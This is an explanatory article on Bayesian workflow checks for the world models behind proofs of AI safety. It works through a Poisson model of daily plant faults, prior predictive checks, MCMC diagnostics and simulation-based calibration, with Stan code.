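# Checking probabilistic world models with Bayesian workflow methods

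## What a world model is, and what it means for one to be wrong

A world model is a mathematical description of an environment that gives the probability of each outcome, depending on what an AI system does. Many world models are computer programs that simulate the environment, including random events. A program for a power grid might draw random weather, demand and equipment failures, and follow their effects hour by hour. Proving that an AI system will rarely cause harm requires such a description, because the system's output leads to harm through its effects on the environment. Any mistake in the program carries over to the proof. Statisticians who write their own simulation programs, many of them working with the programming language Stan, have developed a series of checks for finding such mistakes.

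### Proofs relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable and how rare unacceptable ones must be. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee does not depend on understanding how the AI works internally. The proposal is a response to the limits of safety testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

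How much detail a world model needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. A model supporting a claim about collisions can leave out the price of fuel, for example. But the model should include every effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should err towards allowing too much. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, so they want the model to be open to audit, or to monitoring while the system runs.

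Researchers disagree about whether safety proofs of this kind are worth having, but the result of any such proof is conditional on the world model. The statistician George Box made the general point in 1976, in a passage that the reading notes *Aspects of scientific method* reproduce. In pure mathematics, he argued, the question is whether B follows if A is true, and the answer has no bearing on whether A is true in real life. A safety proof takes the world model as A, so it cannot show that the model is true.

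### A plant with two faults a day

Suppose an AI scheduler decides which machines in a plant run, for how long, and when they stop for maintenance. Under its schedule, the machines have an average of 2 faults a day. The repair crew can handle a few faults, but ten or more in one day would overwhelm it. The specification therefore allows ten or more faults on at most 1 day in 10,000, a probability of 0.0001.

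The engineers' world model treats the daily count as Poisson, the distribution that arises when faults occur independently and at a constant rate. With a rate of 2 per day, the probability of exactly k faults is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. Ten faults have probability 0.0000382, eleven 0.0000069, twelve 0.0000012, and all higher counts together about 0.0000002. The probability of ten or more faults in a day is therefore 0.0000465, or one day in 59 years. That is less than half of what the specification allows, so the proof succeeds, and its mathematics is correct.

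Now let the real plant differ from the model in one of two ways.

In reality A the rate is not constant. Heat, a worn batch of parts or a full order book makes some days worse than others, and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 2 and variance 4, where a Poisson count with mean 2 has variance 2. The number of tails before the second head in a series of fair coin tosses has exactly this distribution. There are ten or more tails if the first eleven tosses contain at most one head. Of the 2,048 sequences of eleven tosses, one has no heads and eleven have a single head, so the probability is 12/2048, or 0.0059. This is about 126 times the figure in the proof, and the plant averages about two such days a year.

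In reality B, the Poisson model is right on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, a common cause, such as a power supply failure, takes down many machines together and produces about 20 faults. Such a day almost always exceeds the limit of ten faults, so the probability of exceeding the limit on any given day is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0000465, or about 0.00105, which is ten times what the specification allows.

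| | Mean faults per day | Variance | Probability of ten or more | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson model | 2 | 2 | 0.0000465 | once in 59 years |
| Reality A | 2 | 4 | 0.0059 | twice a year |
| Reality B | 2.02 | about 2.3 | 0.00105 | once in 2.6 years |

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula for models that fail occasionally. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification over n steps of the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula suits Reality B. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and a horizon of 365 days, it gives 0.999^365, or 0.69. This is also the chance that a full year of records contains no breakdown, which would leave nobody at the plant with a reason to suspect one. The formula does not suit Reality A, because the model there is somewhat wrong every day and no small ε describes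 it. In either case, ε has to come from outside the proof.

### The model as a program

So far the rate of 2 was simply given. In practice the engineers would estimate it from records. In Bayesian statistics they begin with a prior, which is what they assume about the rate before the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data given a particular rate. The posterior is what they believe about the rate after the data, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the product of the other two:

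p(rate | data) ∝ p(rate) × p(data | rate)

A probabilistic program is a world model written as code that draws random values and that its user can condition on data. Stan is a language for writing such programs. The plant's model takes a few lines:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=1> D;                // days on record
  array[D] int<lower=0> faults;  // faults counted on each day
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0> lambda;          // average faults per day
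}
model {
  lambda ~ gamma(4, 2);          // prior
  faults ~ poisson(lambda);      // likelihood
}
generated quantities {
  int new_day = poisson_rng(lambda);  // simulate one new day
  int bad_day = new_day >= 10;        // 1 if it breaks the limit
}
```

The prior puts 95% of its probability between roughly 0.5 and 4.4 faults a day. The last block simulates a new day and records whether it has ten or more faults, so the program can be used as a world model as well as to estimate a rate. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) stress that estimation needs only the likelihood, while most checks need a model that can generate data. Two models with the same likelihood give the same estimates but can simulate different data.

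For this small model, the posterior has a formula. It is a gamma distribution whose parameters are 4 plus the number of faults and 2 plus the number of days. Most models have no such formula, so Stan draws samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC algorithms move step by step through the possible parameter values and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

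### Misspecification, and what it is easy to mistake for it

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the real process. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines this formally as the case where the data come from some distribution g and no parameter value θ makes the model's distribution p(·; θ) equal to g. The Poisson model of the plant is misspecified under both realities. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so no rate can yield a mean of 2 with a variance of 4. In the other reality, no single rate can yield both ordinary days at 2 faults and a day with 20 once in every 1,000.

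Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which member of the model's family is the right one, and data reduce it. With 20 faults in 10 days, the posterior for the daily fault rate has a standard deviation of 0.41. Averaging over that uncertainty puts the chance of a ten-fault day at 0.000128, which is above the limit, so the proof fails because there is too little data. The chance drops to 0.000053 with 200 faults in 100 days, and to 0.000047 with 2,000 faults in 1,000 days, which is almost what a rate of exactly 2 would give.

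Suppose instead that those 1,000 days come from reality A. The posterior for a Poisson rate depends only on the number of days and the total number of faults. If the total is again 2,000, the engineers get the same posterior and the same probability of 0.000047, when the true probability is 0.0059. Another thousand days would only make them more confident in this wrong answer. Jewson explains that under misspecification the posterior concentrates on the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the real one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that collecting more data generally does not fix the problem. The posterior also understates the margin of error. After 1,000 days its standard deviation is 0.045, but the average of 1,000 counts with variance 4 has a standard deviation of 0.063.

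A poor prior usually does less harm, since its influence shrinks as data accumulate. Some researchers still count it as misspecification. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) calls a model misspecified when its prior and likelihood together generate the wrong distribution of data, and reports an experiment in which a wrong prior spoiled the inference just as a wrong likelihood did. That definition suits neural networks that learn to do inference from the model's own simulations. For a plant with years of records, the narrower definition has the advantage of identifying the error that more data will not correct.

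A coding error is a mismatch between the model the engineers intended and the program they wrote. If the last line of the program above had `> 10` in place of `>= 10`, the computed risk at a rate of 2 would fall without any warning to 0.0000083, less than a fifth of the correct figure for the Poisson model. Gelman and colleagues point out that the standard MCMC diagnostics cannot detect when a program computes correctly but encodes a different model than its author intended. Correcting the line would restore the Poisson answer, but that answer could still be wrong if the faults do not follow a Poisson distribution.

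Finally, the inference algorithm can fail even when the model and the code are both right. In *Statistical Workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) simulated 100 data sets from a model of how a toxin's dose affects the death rate of rats. They then fitted the same model to each data set, so a mismatch between the model and the real process could not explain a bad fit. Many of the fits looked fine. In one that did not, the true slope in the simulation was 10.5, but the average of the sampled values was above 95,000. A diagnostic that compares parallel runs of the sampler showed that they had not converged. That data set contained too little information to set an upper limit on the slope, and the prior didn't set one either, so the sampler moved towards ever larger values.

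### Adequate for what?

No world model of a real plant will be exactly true, so misspecification alone is not a reason to reject one. Box accepted that all models are wrong and concluded that scientists should watch for the errors that matter. He wrote that it makes no sense to worry about mice "when there are tigers abroad", a remark that *Aspects of scientific method* also reproduces.

In *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) borrow the statisticians Kass and Wasserman's comparison to a clock, which people call correct if its inaccuracy doesn't affect what they use it for. Nott and colleagues reserve the word "misspecified" for models that an analyst is unwilling to act on. It is safer to use two words, because a safety argument depends on the difference between them. A model is misspecified if its family leaves out the real process and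 adequate if it is close enough to reality for a stated use, and many models are both.

In reality A, for example, the plant's Poisson model is adequate for a storekeeper who orders spare parts by the year. It predicts 730 faults a year, and the plant will have 730 on average. The total varies more from year to year than the model implies, with a standard deviation of 38 instead of 27, but a slightly larger reserve covers the extra variation. For the engineer responsible for the specification, the same model is off by a factor of 126.

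The engineer's use of the model also determines how much error is tolerable. The model puts the risk at 0.0000465 and the specification allows 0.0001, so the proof's conclusion still holds if the model understates the risk by a factor of up to about 2.15. In Reality B the model understates the risk by a factor of more than 20, which is far outside that margin too. The model describes 999 days in 1,000 perfectly, but it is inadequate here because the specification concerns what happens on the remaining days.

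### The order of the checks

Bayesian inference in the strict sense ends with the posterior. Gelman and colleagues use "Bayesian workflow" for the larger process of building a model, fitting it, checking and improving it, and comparing it with other models. Their 2020 paper traces the general concept to Savage in 2016, Gabry and colleagues in 2019 and Betancourt in 2020, and says Gelman had discussed several of the components in 2011, though "not in a coherent way". Ten people wrote the paper, and Stan's *New paper on Bayesian workflow* (2020), the blog post that announced it, mentions that they disagreed about various important topics.

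The book-length version is *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026). According to the announcement *The Bayesian Workflow book is coming!*, it has fewer than 200 pages of general material and another 300 pages of case studies. The book's website describes it as a flexible framework and "not a checklist or cookbook".

The steps of a Bayesian workflow have a natural order. Before touching any data, the modeller simulates from the model to see what its assumptions imply. The modeller then fits the model and checks whether the algorithm worked. Next, the modeller checks simulations from the fitted model against the data, compares models by how well they predict observations held back from the fit, and varies the assumptions to see which conclusions change. Finally, the modeller revises whatever failed and starts again. Gelman and colleagues warn that any such ordering oversimplifies.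 Real analyses go back and forth, most skip some steps, and modellers take shortcuts when they lack time or computing power.

Betancourt's version, *Principled Bayesian Workflow*, sorts the checks by what they test: whether the model is consistent with expert knowledge of the field, whether the software can fit it accurately, whether the inferences will be informative enough, and whether the model is rich enough to capture the relevant structure of the real process. Only the last is about misspecification, but a failure in any of the others can be mistaken for it.

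The 2020 paper was written for applied statisticians and the people who write their software, without safety proofs in mind. The later sections therefore apply each check to the plant to see whether it would detect reality A, where the extra variance appears in every ordinary month of records, and whether it would detect reality B, where the records look Poisson until the first breakdown.

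## Simulate from the model before using any data

The first check needs no fault records. A model with a prior already implies what the records should look like, so the modeller can generate some and ask whether anyone who knows the plant would believe them. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check, and it goes as follows:

1. Choose a few summaries that an expert can judge, such as the average number of faults per day over a year, and write down limits for them.
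2. Draw a value for each parameter from the prior.
3. Simulate a complete data set with those values and compute the summaries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or so, and count the data sets that fall outside the limits.

If too many fall outside, the modeller changes the prior, the likelihood or both, and simulates again. The simulated data sets are draws from the prior predictive distribution:

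p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters and y for a whole data set. The formula averages the probability of y over all the parameter values that the prior allows. Nobody has to solve the integral, because drawing θ and then y is enough. In Stan the plant's simulation needs no fitting at all:

```stan
data {
  int<lower=1> D;                           // days to simulate
}
generated quantities {
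  real lambda = exp(normal_rng(0.7, 0.5));  // draw a rate from the prior
  array[D] int faults;
  for (d in 1:D) faults[d] = poisson_rng(lambda);
  real daily_average = sum(faults) * 1.0 / D;
  int worst_day = max(faults);
}
```

The check requires a prior that a program can draw from. A program can't draw from a flat prior over all positive rates because its total probability is infinite. Gelman and colleagues treat such priors as placeholders used while developing a complete model.

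### Limits that an expert can give

Writing down the limits is the hard part, since few maintenance engineers could state a probability distribution for next year's faults. Betancourt instead asks the expert to name, for each summary, a threshold beyond which values would be unreasonable, though not impossible. The threshold only has to be right to an order of magnitude. Someone who knows little physiology can still be confident that a drug does not travel through the bloodstream faster than sound travels through water, about a kilometre per second. Experts who disagree about typical values often agree about which values are unreasonable, and if they don't, the modeller can use the widest threshold.

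The modeller then calculates what share of the simulated distribution lies beyond the thresholds. Betancourt usually accepts anything from 0.1% to 5%. A larger share means that the model often generates data the expert finds absurd, and a much smaller one means that it almost rules out data the expert finds merely odd. Thresholds on observable quantities are easier to get than thresholds on parameters, because the expert needs to know the plant but not the model.

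Suppose the plant's engineers say that a yearly average below 0.5 or above 8 faults a day would make them suspect the counter. The earlier program had a gamma prior on the fault rate itself. Modellers often put a normal prior on the logarithm of the rate instead, which keeps the rate positive and makes it easy to add the effects of heat or workload. A modeller who wanted to assume very little might give that prior a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

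| Prior | Central 95% of rates, in faults per day | Simulated years outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| normal(0, 10) on the log rate | 0.000000003 to 325 million | 89% |
| normal(0.7, 0.5) on the log rate | 0.76 to 5.4 | 0.6% |
| gamma(4, 2) on the rate | 0.5 to 4.4 | 1.9% |

The first prior is wider than it looks on the log scale. It puts 95% of its probability between −19.6 and 19.6, which corresponds to rates from one fault in 890,000 years (e^(−19.6) a day) to about 325 million faults a day (e^19.6).

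The choice of prior would hardly matter with years of records, but it can matter a great deal with few. Suppose the first day passes without a fault, which happens 13.5% of the time at a true rate of 2 faults per day. Under the normal(0, 10) prior, the probability of ten or more faults on the next day is then 0.000015, well below the specification's limit of 0.0001, so the safety proof would succeed after a single quiet day. This happens because the prior puts a quarter of its probability on rates below one fault in 1,000 days, and after a quiet day those rates make up half of the posterior. Under the normal(0.7, 0.5) prior, the probability after the same day is 0.000215, above the limit, and the proof fails, as it should on so little evidence.

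### Air pollution heavier than any on record

The best-known example of this check comes from *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017), which models the concentration of fine particles in the air. It uses direct measurements from 2,980 ground monitors, few of which are in Africa, central Asia and Russia, and satellite estimates to fill the gaps. Three models predict the logarithm of the measured concentration from the logarithm of the satellite estimate. In two of them, the intercept and slope vary by region.

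Gabry and colleagues first tried the kind of priors that people sometimes recommend as vague, with N(0, 100) for the overall intercept and slope and inverse-gamma(1, 100) for the variances between regions. Half of the draws from the inverse-gamma prior imply a standard deviation between regions of more than 12 on the log scale, which is a factor of about 160,000. They call the simulated data "completely impossible" for this application.

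Since the satellite estimates are known to be roughly right, their second set of priors centres on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The simulations became much more believable, although over many repetitions some still exceeded 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which Gabry and colleagues consider very high. They kept these priors as "weakly informative", which by their definition means the simulations should cover every plausible data set, including extreme ones, and exclude completely implausible ones. A reading of 22,000 seems to stretch that definition. This probably does little harm when data from thousands of monitors will correct the priors, but a model that has to bound rare extremes would need tighter ones.

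### Harmless priors that are absurd together

In a large model, priors that each look reasonable on their own can together generate implausible data. Gelman and colleagues show this with a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 100 observations and an independent normal(0, 1) prior on every coefficient. They simulated 1,000 data sets with 2, 4 and 15 yes-or-no predictors and recorded the share of "yes" outcomes in each. The shares are spread out with 2 predictors but pile up near 0 and 1 with 15, so the outcomes within a data set tend to be nearly all the same.

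This happens because the effects add up. A sum of 15 independent normal(0, 1) effects has a standard deviation of √15, or 3.9, and log odds of 3.9 correspond to a probability of 0.98. The plant's model would have the same problem if its log rate were a sum of 15 effects, for heat, a worn batch of parts, a full order book and so on. One normal(0, 1) effect changes the fault rate by a factor of at most 7 in 95% of draws, which an engineer might well accept. On a day when all 15 apply, the factor is about 2,000. Dividing each standard deviation by √15 brings the combined factor back to 7.

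Gelman and colleagues therefore advise tightening the priors as a model grows, or starting from a prior on the outcome and working back to a joint prior on the parameters. They add that vague priors cause the least trouble for parameters that control the centre of a distribution, more for those that control its spread, and the most for those that control its tails. The last case applies here because the plant's specification concerns a tail.

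### Does this smuggle in the data?

A prior predictive check compares the model's simulations with domain knowledge, not observed data. This is the standard reply to the objection that adjusting the prior until the simulations look right means fitting the model by hand, then using the same data again to compute the posterior. Gelman and colleagues say that not needing data is one of the check's advantages, and *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, in the documentation of the Python library ArviZ, prints the "NOT" in this rule in capitals. Betancourt writes that breaking the rule uses the data twice and leaves the model better at describing existing data than at predicting new data.

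The rule is hard to keep because the engineers who set the limits have probably read the fault log. The harm depends on how much information the prior carries. The gamma(4, 2) prior has the same effect on the posterior as two extra days of records with four faults between them, so even if it came straight from the log, the double counting would be trivial next to 1,000 days of records. It would not be trivial for a prior equivalent to a hundred days of records. Writing down the limits before the first simulation, with the reason for each, lets an auditor see where they came from.

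Under the normal(0.7, 0.5) prior, the probability of ten or more faults on a simulated day is 0.0054, or 54 times the limit, mostly because the rate is still uncertain. A modeller who narrowed the prior until this probability met the specification, which is a temptation in a safety case, would be assuming what the proof is supposed to establish.

### Box's test and prior-data conflict

Once there are records, the prior predictive distribution can serve as a formal test. George Box set out the reasoning in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A Bayesian model factors into two parts, p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) p(y). The first is the posterior, which is for estimating the parameters, and the second is the prior predictive distribution, which is for criticising the model. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, give the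 test as a probability:

P = Pr[p(y) ≤ p(y_observed)]

The prior predictive p-value is the chance that the model generates data at least as improbable as the real data. Some argue that if it is very small, the posterior describes the parameters of a model of questionable relevance. Box (1982) held that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation but cannot do the essential part of checking the model, because all its results are conditional on the model.

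An acceptance-testing example in Theimer (2022), *Bayesian Model Checking*, resembles the plant's situation. A system must succeed more than 90% of the time, and the testers want to be at least 90% sure that it does. Someone very confident in the system chooses a beta(99, 1) prior, which carries the weight of 99 successes and one failure. The system then succeeds in only 68 of 80 trials (85%), but the posterior probability that it meets the requirement is still above 90%, so it passes. Box's P is below 0.05, which indicates that the prior conflicts with the data.

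A low P alone does not show whether the problem is the prior, which more data would correct, or the likelihood. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, therefore test the likelihood first and test the prior only if the likelihood passes. They define prior-data conflict as a case where some parameter values explain the data but the prior gives them little or no probability.

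An analyst can detect prior-data conflict by applying Box's test to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameters. For ten yes-or-no trials, this is the number of successes. With a beta(5, 20) prior, which puts the average probability of success at 0.2, nine successes give a P-value of 0.000117 and one success gives 0.737. The result can depend on which form of the statistic the analyst chooses. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) avoids this by measuring the conflict from the posterior. For world models that are simulators with likelihoods that can't be computed, *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) considers checks that need only simulated data.

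The conflict test catches narrow priors in the wrong place, but a vague enough prior always passes it. The plant's normal(0, 10) prior would pass with a P of about 0.35 even if the machines averaged 50 faults a day. Widening a prior until the conflict disappears is therefore easy, but *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) repeats Evans's warning that doing so biases the analysis. Simulating from the model before using any data catches priors that are too wide.

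Neither would catch the extra variance in reality A. The Poisson model's minimal sufficient statistic is the total number of faults, and a total of 2,000 in 1,000 days agrees well with the gamma(4, 2) prior (P is about 0.61), however unevenly the faults are spread over the days. Bailey and Box recommend additional tests on features of the data that might reveal a particular flaw in the model. The ratio of variance to mean would work here, because it lies between 0.91 and 1.09 in 95% of Poisson data sets of this length and would be about 2 in reality A.

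### What the experts do not know

Before any records exist, the modeller has to check the likelihood against what the engineers remember, and the result depends on which summary is used. The yearly average shows nothing wrong with the Poisson model under either reality. The modeller can instead take the simulated years that average about two faults a day and count the days with seven or more. The Poisson model produces one or two such days a year, while reality A would produce about 13. A foreman who remembers a day like that every month would therefore say that the simulation has too few of them.

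For reality B, we check how often the model produces twenty faults in one day. Such a day occurs in about 0.4% of simulated ten-year records, almost only when the prior has drawn a fault rate so high that ordinary days have many faults too. An engineer who was there when the power supply failed would immediately reject these simulations as unrealistic.

At a new plant, nobody has that memory. The check compares the model with what the experts already believe, so it cannot detect a mistake they share with the modeller. It can even make the model worse. If the engineers call twenty faults in a day absurd, a modeller who had allowed for a common cause might remove that allowance to satisfy them. When a summary bears on the specification, it is safer to set the threshold generously on the harmful side and require evidence before lowering it.

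## Decide whether a failed fit means a wrong model

Once the prior simulations look plausible, the modeller fits the model to the records. Sometimes the fit fails, and the program runs for hours or finishes with warnings that its draws are unreliable. The statistician Andrew Gelman advises suspecting the model before buying more computing time. In his 2008 blog post *The folk theorem of statistical computing*, he wrote, "When you have computational problems, often there's a problem with your model." He offered only his own experience as evidence.

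The rule's scope depends on what "model" means. *Provocative Corollary to Andrew Gelman's Folk Theorem*, a reply to a version of the rule from October 2007, remarks that a physicist will think of the physical source, while a statistician means the full statistical model. Gelman and colleagues even count bugs in the code as part of the model. The "problem" may therefore be a typing error, a prior that is too wide, a parameter that the records can't determine, or misspecification. Only misspecification would mean that the plant's safety proof rests on a false description of the plant, so the engineers have to distinguish it from the others.

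### Four warning signs

Stan normally runs four chains from different starting points. It discards the warm-up draws from each chain and keeps the rest. If the algorithm has worked, the chains have all explored the same distribution.

R-hat measures whether they have. For a given parameter, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' means. For long chains,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + V/W)

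If all the chains agree, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. Gelman and colleagues recommend running the chains until R-hat is below 1.01 for every quantity of interest. At 1.01, the standard deviation of the chain means is about 14% of the spread within a chain. At an R-hat of 2, it is 1.7 times that spread, so the chains are sampling different regions. Splitting each chain in half and comparing the halves also reveals a chain that is still drifting.

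Successive draws in a chain are correlated, so 4,000 draws provide less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. If it is 400, the simulation error in a parameter's mean is 1/√400, or 5%, of the posterior standard deviation. That is precise enough for estimating the plant's fault rate, but 4,000 draws are too few for estimating the probability of rare events by simulation. The plant's program simulates one new day per draw. If the probability of ten or more faults in a day is 0.0000465, more than four in five runs of 4,000 draws would contain no such day. The engineers should instead calculate the probability of ten or more faults exactly for each drawn rate and average the results.

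Divergent transitions are specific to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the kind of MCMC that Stan uses. The algorithm treats the current parameter values as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape in which low ground means high posterior probability. It computes the ball's path in short straight steps. Where the ground curves too sharply for the step length, the computed path veers far from the true one and Stan reports a divergence. The chains then tend to miss that region, which biases the estimates.

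The fourth sign is chains stuck at separate modes, which are local peaks of the posterior. R-hat detects this only if the chains start far enough apart to reach different peaks. If every chain misses the same peak, R-hat does not reveal it.

### How a fault in the model stalls the sampler

Suppose an engineer models the log fault rate as a base level plus an adjustment for the crew on duty, but the same crew was on duty throughout. The records then determine only the sum of the two terms. With 2,000 faults, the sum has a posterior standard deviation of 0.022. If both terms have normal(0, 10) priors, their difference has a standard deviation of 14. The posterior is a ridge more than 600 times as long as it is wide, and a sampler whose steps suit the width takes a very long time to travel the length. Priors with a standard deviation of 0.35 would reduce the ratio of length to width to about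 22. A different parameterisation would also help, but the best fix is to drop the crew term, since the records can't be used to estimate it.

Gelman and colleagues show the same effect with a sum of two declining exponentials. They simulated 1,000 data points from the model and then fitted the model to those points. With decay rates of 0.1 and 2.0, the fit ran smoothly and recovered the true values. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the chains converged very poorly, because a single exponential, 1.8e^(−0.135x), is almost indistinguishable from the true curve over the range of the data. Normal(0, 1) priors on all the parameters made the computation more stable. The trouble can also depend on the amount of data. Fitting an eight-parameter model of predator and prey populations produced divergent transitions with 6 data points but ran smoothly with 21.

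A prior that leaves probability on absurd parameter values also causes trouble because the sampler has to evaluate the model at whatever values it visits. A simulator can be slow or unstable at absurd values even if it is quick and accurate at realistic ones.

A failed fit sometimes exposes a false assumption. Gelman and colleagues modelled the success rate of professional golf putts from the player's control over angle and distance. Four chains of 2,000 iterations gave high values of R-hat. There were so many putts from the shortest distances that the binomial likelihood required an almost exact fit there, and no parameter values could provide one while also fitting the longer putts. Gelman and colleagues then added an error term for each distance, and the model fitted without difficulty. The estimated standard deviation of that error was only 0.3 percentage points, which shows that with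 enough data, even a small misfit can keep the chains from converging.

### Correct models that fail to fit

The textbook case is called eight schools. A separate experiment at each school estimated how much coaching raised pupils' scores on a college admission test, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. The usual model is hierarchical, meaning each school has its own true effect θ, drawn from a shared normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation τ are also estimated.

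The estimates are so imprecise that τ could be large or close to zero. The eight effects can differ by tens of points if τ is 10, but they must all lie within a few tenths of a point of μ if τ is 0.1. A plot of one effect against τ is therefore shaped like a funnel, and sampler steps that suit its wide mouth are about a hundred times too long for its narrow neck. Chains that cannot enter the neck miss the small values of τ, and this can happen even if the model is correct.

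The cure is to write the same model differently:

```stan
// centred version: sample the effects directly
theta ~ normal(mu, tau);

// non-centred version: sample standardised effects, then rescale
z ~ normal(0, 1);
theta = mu + tau * z;
```

(In a complete program, the last line belongs in the transformed parameters block.) Both versions imply the same prior, likelihood and predictions. In the second, non-centred version, the sampler works with z, whose prior has the same width whatever τ is, so the funnel disappears. If the measurements are precise, however, the data determine each θ closely, and z has to change whenever τ does. This creates a funnel in the non-centred version, so neither version is a safe default for all data.

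Gelman and colleagues tried to infer the force of gravity between a star and a planet from noisy measurements of the planet's position, using Newton's laws as the model. The first attempt failed badly, even though they had simulated the data from that model. They then fixed everything except k, the strength of the gravitational pull, whose true value was 1. Eight chains still failed to mix, and their running times ranged from about 2 to about 2,000 seconds.

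Plotting the draws, including those from warm-up, showed that each chain had settled at a mode determined by its starting value. A larger k means a stronger pull, which gives a smaller, faster orbit inside the observed one. As k increases, some simulated positions happen to fall close to the measurements taken at the same moments, which creates small bumps in the likelihood. These bumps are artifacts and hold a negligible share of the posterior probability. The chains stuck there ran slowly because computing a fast orbit requires shorter time steps.

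A stronger prior would not have removed the bumps, and more data would have made them steeper. Drawing the starting values from the prior solved the problem, whereas Stan's default had allowed k to start anywhere between 0.14 and 7.4. The lesson also helped with the full seven-parameter model, where the star's position created similar modes. Gelman and colleagues call the slow chains an instance of the folk theorem, but the equations, likelihood and prior did not change, so the stuck chains are better regarded as a fault in how the algorithm started. The researchers changed the starting values only after they had compared each chain's predictions with the data, worked out where the modes came from and established that the modes hardly mattered.

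### Wrong models that fit without a warning

Under reality A, the plant's Poisson model badly understates the risk, yet the sampler runs perfectly. The posterior is the same as for a plant whose counts really are Poisson, so the diagnostics are the same too. The diagnostics don't reveal the problem under reality B either, because one day with 20 faults in a record of 1,000 moves the estimated rate only from 2 to about 2.02 and leaves the posterior as smooth as before.

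In *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) use small examples to show that the number of peaks in the posterior doesn't settle whether the model is wrong. In the first, the data form two clusters, around 5 and −5, but the model assumes a single cluster. The posterior has one smooth peak at about 5/3, where there are almost no data. In the second, the model correctly assumes two clusters, but with 30 data points the posterior has a spurious second peak, where the clusters have swapped places, and four of the eight chains get stuck there.

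In the third example, a single-cluster model is fitted to data from two equally common clusters with long tails. Both peaks correspond to real data, but with 100 data points, the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on one of them, so its predictions describe only half the data. Here the stuck chains are a sign of misspecification. A perfect sampler would have visited just one peak, which would have hidden the problem.

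For chains that do not mix, Yao and colleagues propose stacking, which weights each chain by how well it predicts observations left out of the fit. In the third example, stacking gave the right-hand peak a weight of 0.52, close to the true value of 0.5. A high Pareto k warns that the calculation may be unreliable. The stacked result is generally not the Bayesian posterior. Stacking also doesn't help in the first example, because every chain finds the same wrong peak.

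### Simulation-based calibration

The diagnostics so far examine one fit at a time. One successful recovery of known parameters proves little, since code that makes every posterior far too wide would also pass. Equally, a correct 95% interval misses the true value in one run out of twenty. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn the idea into a proper test, usually known as SBC. For the plant it would go like this:

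1. Draw a fault rate from the prior.
2. Simulate 1,000 days of faults at that rate.
3. Fit the model to the simulated records and keep 99 posterior draws, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below the rate from step 1. This is its rank, a number from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat 2,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If everything works, each rank should occur about 20 times. The reason is that the joint probability of a rate λ and records y factors in two ways:

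p(λ) p(y | λ) = p(y) p(λ | y)

The simulation draws the rate first and then the records, as on the left-hand side. Drawing the records first and then the rate from the posterior, as on the right-hand side, would give pairs with the same distribution. Given the records, the original rate is therefore one more draw from the posterior. Together with the other 99, it makes 100 independent draws from one distribution, so each draw is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

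The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong. A hump in the middle means that the computed posteriors are too wide on average, and a U shape means that they are too narrow. If high ranks are too common, the computed values are too low. For the plant, a U shape or an excess of high ranks would be the most worrying, because either the computed uncertainty or the computed fault rate would be too low.

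SBC detects mismatches between two descriptions of the same model, the simulator and the program that fits it. Ranking the fault rate would not reveal the slip from `>= 10` to `> 10` in the plant's program, because the rate is correct. The engineers should also rank the probability of a bad day, which is the quantity the specification concerns. If one engineer writes the simulator correctly and another makes the slip in the program, the program's probabilities will be several times too low, and nearly every rank will be 99. If the same engineer copies the faulty line into both, the histogram will be flat, so SBC will miss the slip.

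In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) used simulation-based calibration (SBC) to test three ways of programming a set of proportions in increasing order, a problem from the Stan forum. One version had an exponent that was off by one. This biased the results only somewhat, so an informal look would probably have missed the error, but SBC found it within a few hundred simulations.

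Whether SBC detects an error depends on which quantities are ranked. A program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes SBC for every individual parameter. Modrák and colleagues therefore recommend also ranking the joint likelihood, the probability of the whole data set given the parameters, which exposed such a program after a handful of simulations. When a program skipped one of 3 data points, the joint likelihood revealed the error after about 20 simulations. When it skipped one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the skipped point alone revealed the error fairly quickly.

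The test can't show that the model is false, whichever quantity the engineers choose, because it never uses the real records. They simulate Poisson counts, fit a Poisson model and find that it fits. A model in which the phase of the moon sets the fault rate would also pass, as long as the simulator and the fitting program both used that model. Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both state this limit and refer readers to checks against real data for detecting a wrong model.

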